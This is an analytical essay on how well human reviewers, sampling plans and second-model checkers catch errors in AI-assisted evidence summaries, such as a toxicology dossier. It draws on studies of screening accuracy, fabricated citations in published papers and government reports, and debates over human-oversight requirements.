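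Review teams differ widely in how much of this output they look at. In *Teacher Coaching and Consultation with Active Components*, a review about schools, two people independently reassessed all of the AI's decisions, 341 on abstracts and 83 on full texts, where possible without seeing what the AI had decided. That is a strong safeguard, but it can't have saved much screening time. *Prime Editing for Precision Genetic Medicine*, which has a single author, used GPT-5.6 Sol for a first classification of the literature. Inconsistencies were found only during review of the manuscript, a later check than the one meant to catch them. The author then screened the candidate studies again by hand.

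In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) propose testing three models on a sample that people have screened, then showing people only the abstracts on which the models disagree. People would therefore not see a study that all three models wrongly discarded. Across six datasets, the models agreed on about four in five abstracts. Where they agreed, they found 98% or more of the relevant studies in three datasets, but only 85% in another.

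### People make mistakes without AI too

Unaided human work should not be treated as the truth. In the first table, 11 per cent of the items in the human-only column were wrong, although the reviewers were experienced teams doing their normal jobs.

*Trust, validation, and accountability* (Fleurence and Chhatwal, 2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers used an AI workflow to reproduce and update a whole issue of Cochrane reviews in two days. AI-assisted screening found 96.7% of eligible studies, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%. In extraction, the AI system was right 93.1% of the time and people 79.7%. The human reviewers missed about 18% of eligible studies, but an often-cited estimate puts the loss from two-person screening at only about 3%. That difference suggests that results depend heavily on the topic and on who decides which studies were eligible.

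Some of these human errors changed a conclusion. One Cochrane review had found no clear effect of special nutrition before surgery on how long patients stayed in hospital. The AI workflow found five more eligible studies, and when these were included, patients who received the nutrition stayed about a day less on average. This kind of search is the most likely way to find something like the missing two-year study of substance X.

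Other evidence for AI assistance is less substantial. Fleurence and Chhatwal also cite pilot experiments in which the share of relevant studies found rose by over 70% with help from AI. Those experiments, reported in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, had two participants, who picked ten likely studies from lists of 100. For half the lists, AI had already ranked the studies.

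### References to papers that do not exist

Studies of working reviews usually involve people who know that someone will check their output, but published papers show what gets through when nobody announces a check. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited millions of biomedical papers for an article in *The Lancet*. They found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, and the number had grown twelvefold in three years. None of the papers had a correction or retraction.

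That is at most about 0.15% of the millions of papers. The growth is more worrying than the level, because Topaz expects some of these references to end up in clinical guidelines. A source link would not protect the toxicologist either, because the assistant could cite a real paper whose key claim rests on an invented one, and the link would still open and the passage would still match.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and flagged 2,530 that it could not match. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking the flags by hand. They confirmed fewer than a third of them, finding 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or about 1% of the papers. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from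 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Human carelessness probably explains some of the earlier cases, since the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

The same group asked 13 language models for references in computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the references they gave did not exist. The models wrote these references without looking them up, so an assistant that retrieves documents first should do far better. The gap between these rates and the 1% of papers suggests that most invented references never reach print, either because authors remove them or because most authors don't ask a model for references in this way.

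### Failures in official documents

Three public cases from government show different points at which review can fail.

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The department had paid about A$440,000 for an independent assessment, so it was paying for expert review as well as a written report. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and the firm repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood. Little is publicly known about who, if anyone, at Deloitte or the department had checked the references.

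South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for comment in 2026, then withdrew it because its reference list included fictitious sources. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The fictitious sources discredited the whole document, regardless of the quality of the policy itself.

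The third case is Elsa, the assistant that FDA promises to pair with expert verification. In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, and the commissioner said that staff did not have to use it. Employees noticed these mistakes, which is evidence that review can work, but one employee told CNN that the extra vigilance took more time than the tool saved. FDA has since improved Elsa and extended its use, so a report from 2025 is a poor guide to how often it errs now.

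Cases like these don't show how often errors occur, because reporters don't cover the hundreds of reports without invented references, and nobody knows how many official documents AI helped to write. The cases also come from policy and consulting, where no rule like 21 CFR 211.22(c) names a person who must approve the output.

They also all concern the easiest kind of error to prove, a source that doesn't exist. Anyone can discover that by searching for the title, without understanding the subject. A title search won't reveal that a real study doesn't support the claim it is cited for, and people made that kind of error long before language models. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have cited it more than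 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. By 2017, fewer than a fifth of those citations had mentioned that the letter was only about patients in hospital.

An organisation that publishes an invented reference has therefore skipped a check that takes a minute, and it probably hasn't done the harder ones either. But the absence of invented references doesn't show that the harder checks were done. A company could use software to remove every fake reference from the summary of substance X and still have 10 in statement 140.

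### Why people skip the check

In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu, Qiu and their group, 76.7% of those who review papers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 74.5% of all respondents considered peer review ineffective at catching citation errors. As authors, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. The sample is small, and the true figures could well be higher because people may understate such habits.

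Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers for conferences on AI and human-computer interaction to find out why. One reason was time, since the average paper at CHI, one of these conferences, cited about 15 works in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. One reviewer said that only three to five of a hundred citations might matter. Reviewers concentrated on citations that supported a paper's main claim to novelty. They tended to skip background material, especially if it sounded reasonable and agreed with what they already knew.

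Concentrating on surprising results works badly for checking language models, whose mistakes usually sound reasonable, though it is a sensible way to use limited time. In a toxicology summary, the reviewer would check a surprising result closely but pass over "no harm at 10 mg per kg" if that figure is typical for such chemicals.

Reviewers' knowledge also limits what they can check. One reviewer said that outside their own field they could not verify 90% of the citations, and another avoided strong criticism in areas where they felt unsure. If a company assigns a liver specialist to review a reproductive study, the specialist may sign off without checking it thoroughly.

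Responsibility for checking citations was also unclear. Some reviewers thought checking the literature was the author's job. Fang and colleagues read the reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. Only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't specify how many. Several reviewers concluded that citation checking was not really part of the assessment. This may explain much of the difference from the evidence reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, where the reviewer's whole task was to verify the model's entries.

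People who use the models themselves seem more suspicious. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI for literature reviews. The researchers did not trust its references, and typically copied each title into Google Scholar, which only establishes that the paper exists, or compared a summary with the original PDF. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," said one who used such models daily. They described the checking as slow, and had to switch between separate tools for finding papers, verifying them and drafting. They also had to repeat some checks, because citations could shift to a different claim when the model revised a text.

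Reviewers usually start by trusting the author. Those in Fang's interviews assumed that citations were sound until they found a mistake, though some had recently become warier because of AI. Authors and reviewers can then each check less carefully, because the author expects peer review to catch errors and the reviewer expects the author to have looked for them. Topaz, who had been studying AI for 15 years, told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a fake citation, which passed several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

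Fleurence and Chhatwal have the same fear about the assessment of medicines, where reviewers might rely on models and organisations might rely on vendors until nobody is clearly accountable. For substance X, the toxicologist might assume that the software had verified the links, the quality unit might assume that the toxicologist had opened them, and the agency might assume that the company had done both.

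The agency may not know there was AI output to check. Baser cites an audit of 1,391 documents from health technology assessments by three agencies between 2023 and 2025. Three of the documents disclosed any use of AI or machine learning. Some companies surely weren't using it yet, but with so few disclosures, an assessor has little way to tell which summaries need a closer look.

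## How much checking is enough, and how should it be divided?

A company that cannot check every statement will probably check a sample. If the toxicologist picks 60 statements at random from a large batch, compares each with its source and finds no errors, the error rate in the batch could still be almost 5%.

### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of the statements is wrong, a randomly chosen statement is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

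(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Statements checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The 60-item case comes from a July 2026 paper by Descamps and colleagues on AI in systematic reviews. ScitoVation cites it as a warning that finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove the error rate is zero.

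The formula assumes a random sample. Checking the first 60 statements, or the 60 with the shortest sources, gives weak evidence about the rest. The formula also assumes that the toxicologist notices every error in the sample. The CSIRO volunteers who had the full article caught an estimated 74% of wrong answers. At that rate, the bound after finding no errors in 60 statements is 6.6% instead of 4.9%. Volunteers who had a model's explanation caught an estimated 40%, which raises the bound to about 12%.

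The formula is also meant for large batches. For a single summary of 200 statements, the exact figures are somewhat better, because each check reduces the number of statements that could still contain an error. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the toxicologist can be 95% sure that the other 140 statements contain at most eight. To be 95% sure that the whole summary contains at most one error, they would have to check 155 statements and find nothing wrong, and they might as well then check the other 45.

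Companies that produce many summaries can pool their samples. Five samples of 60 items with no errors make 300 items, which puts the upper bound on the error rate below 1% if the same version of the assistant wrote all five summaries from similar documents. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related kind of pooling to hospitals. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary, and each kind produces only a few reports of missing information. The hospital has to combine the reports to see that the model drops information when its input is too long.

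### How many errors remain after review

Suppose that 5% of the 200 statements in the draft are wrong. This is an assumption, but a moderate one. It lies between the 1% that Bassan and colleagues cite for narrow tasks and the 13% of incorrect extractions in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*. The draft then has 10 errors, and the expected number left after review is:

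errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 5% of 200 statements are wrong, a reviewer who catches 74% of the errors will miss an average of 2.6 of the ten (200 × 0.05 × 0.26), and one who catches 40% will miss 6. Even the better reviewer has only about a 5% chance of finding all ten (0.74^10). If the toxicologist resembles the volunteers with the full article in other ways too, they will reject about 17 correct statements, more than twice the number of wrong ones they catch.

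How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss the same errors:

| Errors left out of 10 | Each reviewer catches 74% | Each reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Two reviewers whose misses are independent | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Two reviewers, with two errors that neither can see | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Two reviewers who miss exactly the same errors | 2.6 | 6.0 |

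Suppose there are ten errors, and two of them are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because both read the same badly parsed table. A reviewer who catches 74% of all the errors must then catch 7.4 of the eight visible ones. Two such reviewers together miss almost none of the visible errors, but they still miss the two invisible ones, so adding the second reviewer removes only about half an error.

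The second person's misses are more likely to be independent of the first's if they work from the original report and can't see the first person's decisions. In the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, AI-assisted and unaided extraction seem to have produced errors mostly on different items, which is encouraging. The software vendor Covidence likewise argues in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* that human errors tend to be varied, and that the structure of errors matters as well as the rate.

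Independent reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If each reviewer finds seven errors and five are on both lists, the total is probably about 7 × 7 / 5, or 10. Together they have found nine different errors, so about one remains. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. But if there are errors that neither reviewer can see, the two lists may overlap almost completely, and the estimate of remaining errors will be near zero even though those errors are still there.

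### How many hours this takes

The CSIRO volunteers took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article, which would be about two and a half hours for 200 statements. A toxicologist would need far longer. The volunteers judged five answers about each popular-science article, so they already knew the text by the later ones. They only had to mark each answer right or wrong, not write a correction, and the average covers only the answers they judged correctly. A toxicologist has to find the right page in a long report, read a table with its footnotes, perhaps redo a unit conversion, and then start again with a different study. A better guide is probably the pace of the doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues, who took six minutes per fact, or 20 hours for 200 statements.

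Checking everything is not feasible for larger projects. Macnamara (2026) describes a test by Jansen and colleagues in which eight language models extracted hundreds of thousands of values from published studies in a combined time of under an hour. A human coder would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours or more, over three years of full-time work. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so a small pilot could at least show a company where to concentrate its checks.

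For substance X, the company could sort statements by consequence. Suppose 30 of the 200 bear directly on the exposure limit, such as doses, unit conversions and whether an effect counts as harm. With the same error rate throughout, these 30 contain 1.5 errors on average and the other 170 contain 8.5. The following table assumes six minutes per check, a catch rate of 74% and independent misses:

| Plan | Hours of review | Errors left in the 30 | Errors left in the other 170 |
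|---|---|---|---|
| One person checks everything | 20 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Two people check everything | 40 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Two people check the 30, one checks the rest | 23 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Two people check the 30, one checks a random 60 of the rest | 12 | 0.1 | 6.3 |

Having a second person check only the 30 most important statements looks like the best use of time. It adds three hours to the work of one reviewer and removes about three-quarters of the errors that would otherwise remain in those statements. The 12-hour plan leaves many more errors in the background material, and its sample of 60 is mainly useful for showing whether the rest needs checking. On average the toxicologist would find about two errors in the sample, which is a good reason to check the other 110 statements, but about one time in ten they would find none and leave those statements unchecked.

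Assuming an equal error rate probably understates the errors in the critical statements. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a small case study with GPT-4, AI and manual extraction agreed on all 10 study designs but on only 18 of 30 items about the studies' content. If 20% of the 30 critical statements were wrong, one reviewer would leave about 1.6 errors among them and two would leave 0.4. This strengthens the case for a second reviewer, but even 0.4 remaining errors is hardly reassuring when one of the statements could be an exposure limit.

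### A second model as the checker

A second model could read all 200 statements in minutes, but it might approve a wrong dose because the first model confidently described how carefully it had checked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for this gullibility and found almost the opposite problem.

The 19 "compliance tasks" were restaurant recommendations. A user might ask for an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The checking model was given the candidate restaurants, short excerpts from real customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every requirement or broke exactly one. When the recommendation broke a requirement, the excerpts always included one that revealed the violation.

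The researchers kept all this fixed and varied the account of the assistant's work, which they call a procedural trace. Some recommendations had no trace, while others came with a four-step summary or a detailed walk-through of each requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the wrong recommendation broke. Separately, the researchers varied whether each excerpt included the name of the restaurant it described. They analysed 4,551 judgments.

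They interpreted the results using signal detection theory, which separates two things that a single accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is how well a checker can tell good work from bad, and the criterion is how much doubt it takes before the checker rejects something. A checker can become less accurate because its sensitivity falls or because it becomes more suspicious, and these problems have different remedies.

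The checkers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when there was no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, and in 98% of these cases they named the requirement that the restaurant broke. But when the excerpts did not name the restaurant, the share of *correct* recommendations they rejected also rose, from 39% with no trace to 60% with the detailed ones. Most of the increase came from three open-weight models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

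Judging by the reasons the models gave, about 60% of these false alarms occurred because the models couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt was about. Naming the restaurant eliminated this reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. But the three open-weight models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed. Qwen was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one (94.4 and 94.9 out of 100), so a company could not use its confidence to filter out false alarms.

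At the pooled rates, a checker for the summary of substance X would find nearly all 10 errors, but it would also flag about 74 of the 190 correct statements with no trace and 114 with a detailed one. At six minutes per flag, the toxicologist would spend over eight hours reviewing flags with no trace and over twelve with a detailed one.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong items, the detailed trace is worth using only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. For substance X, where errors are much rarer, the same rates give a figure close to 300. That many false alarms would take up about 30 hours of a toxicologist's time, and a tenfold mistake in an exposure limit could easily do more harm than that. However, the detailed trace reduced misses from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgments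 in the experiment, so this result is a poor basis for choosing longer traces.

The near-perfect detection doesn't carry over to toxicology either. The experiment is comparable to giving a model statement 140 together with a correctly parsed page 34. Chen and colleagues did not test errors whose evidence was hard to find or absent, and no people judged the same items. Restaurant reviews are also easier to understand than liver pathology. The experiment is more useful as a guide to what the checker's prompt should contain. The prompt should include the statement and the source passages, each labelled with its substance, study and dose group, but probably not the first model's account of how carefully it worked.

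A checker from a different vendor may make different mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed. *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a systematic review, used AI systems from different vendors for screening and extraction. The main extraction matched a reference standard built from the source texts for 85% to 100% of records, depending on the field. The review describes this only as agreement between independent machine readings, which could all have misread the same table.

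Kellogg and colleagues propose having models screen everything and people review the flagged cases, with separate oversight for the riskiest uses. They also want people to "audit the auditor" from time to time. This division of labour is sensible, but they have not tested it. An error the model fails to flag would never reach a person, so the toxicologist should also check a random sample of the statements that passed.

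### Which ways of dividing the work have evidence behind them

The main options differ a lot in how well researchers have tested them:

| Design choice | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Check statements according to their consequences | Bassan and colleagues and Kellogg and colleagues recommend versions of it | Untested |
| Show source passages before any explanation by a model | In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught far more errors with passages alone than with explanations alone | Partly tested, on lay readers; nobody tested the order |
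| Have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's | The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all did this, so there was no comparison group | Untested |
| Plant errors to measure catch rates | Researchers do this in experiments, and drug factories do something similar with staff who inspect vials | Untested as a routine for AI output |
| Search separately for omitted studies | In the Cochrane test, an AI workflow found eligible studies that people had missed | Partly tested, but not as a check on an AI summary |

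Having reviewers record their own answer first is a good candidate for the 30 critical statements despite the lack of evidence, because it takes only a few extra seconds once page 34 is open. The software can then compare the reviewer's number with the AI's, which also catches errors a tired reviewer would have missed, such as looking at a 1 and accepting a 10.

The company could estimate its own catch rate by planting errors, but it would need many of them. If a toxicologist catches 15 of 20, the best estimate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. With 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%. The company would have to spread that many over several months or several reviewers. This would also keep errors rare, as they are in real work, whereas 20 planted errors in one summary would put reviewers on alert. The software would need to keep a list of the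 planted errors and block the release of any document that still contained one.

The same test gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the toxicologist catches 75% of the planted errors and also finds six real ones, the draft probably contained about 6 / 0.75 = 8 real errors, so about two remain. This estimate is only right if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange because a subtle misreading of a study is much harder to imitate than a wrong digit.

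Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests that use faulty output. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that the reviewer has been trained and knows about over-reliance, but not whether the reviewer finds errors. The tests do show this, but they require people who know how to run such studies, may not transfer from one setting to another, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. The researchers suggest using a checklist first and testing where it doesn't give a clear answer, though they have no trial results to show how well this combination works.

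None of these checks on written statements would reveal an omission. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, 83 of 164 errors by OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, were omissions of information in the source, and only 14 were inventions. For the studies that matter most, someone therefore also has to read the study's report and check what the summary leaves out.

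Sampling is a weak safeguard against missing studies. Suppose the assistant discarded 3,000 abstracts, and the toxicologist rereads 299 at random and finds none that the assistant should have kept. The rest could still include as many as 28 relevant studies, possibly including the two-year study of substance X. A separate search is a better use of the time, especially if it uses a different method, such as following the reference lists of known studies or looking specifically for harm at low doses.

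### Does a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world, which assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green finds that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. The requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, and when a mistake gets through, the blame falls on that person instead of on those who chose the tool.

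This could happen with substance X. The toxicologist's name and the time of approval are on statement 140. The record is less likely to show that a manager bought the assistant to save time and allowed one afternoon for checking that needed 20 hours.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. After adoption, it should monitor the results. For a drug company, this would mean measuring reviewers' catch rates before putting the assistant into use, which is more than any of the medicines rules and drafts plainly require.

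Some of the replies dispute how bad the evidence is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls it mixed and cites cases in which operators did find a system's errors. It also describes systems that propose a set of answers with a known probability of including the right one, and ask a person to choose only when the set has more than one answer. On some tasks, having people choose from such a set made the person and system together more accurate. For statement 140, the toxicologist would see "1 or 10" and have to check which was right. There is reason for caution, because the radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came with alternatives, although that list had no known probability of including the right answer.

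Sterz and colleagues go on to ask what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The toxicologist can reject a statement, and the rejection changes the summary.
- **Epistemic access.** They can open the study report and know enough to interpret it.
- **Self-control.** They are able to keep their attention on the task, which may be impossible if it is long and dull enough.
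- **Fitting intentions.** They want to find errors, and not just to finish by Friday.

On this account, the first three are enough to make a person morally responsible. This partly answers the complaint about blame, because a company that withholds the time or the documents can't fairly hold the toxicologist responsible for what they missed, although it may still try to.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism and warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and would divide it among several layers. At the company, the toxicologist would correct individual statements, someone else would track error rates across projects and have the system changed if they rose, and a compliance officer would enforce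 the rules. The wrong dose would then be partly the fault of whoever should have noticed that the assistant misreads tables.

Another defence of human review is that it serves purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, notes that scholars often justify oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy. This is a good reason to have a person decide whether a liver change counts as harm, since that decision involves judgement and somebody should answer for it. It is a weak reason, though, to have a person check that 200 numbers were copied correctly if they miss a quarter of the mistakes.

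Green's objection is also weaker for extraction than for many government decisions. An official overseeing a prediction of someone's future behaviour often can't look up the right answer, but the toxicologist can open page 34. In the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues, which is close to the evidence Green asks for, a model with a human check did about as well as people alone. No such comparison exists for toxicology summaries, and the objection still mostly applies to omitted studies, because the reviewer has no page to open.

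The strongest practical objection to the proposal is that extensive testing could place an undue burden on the companies that provide and use AI systems. Langer and colleagues raise this concern, but they also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. A modest version seems manageable here, since checking 60 statements with planted errors would take each toxicologist about six hours. If they caught only 40% of the wrong doses, the company would know before anyone signed that its process was at fault, and it could change the screen, the workload or the tool.
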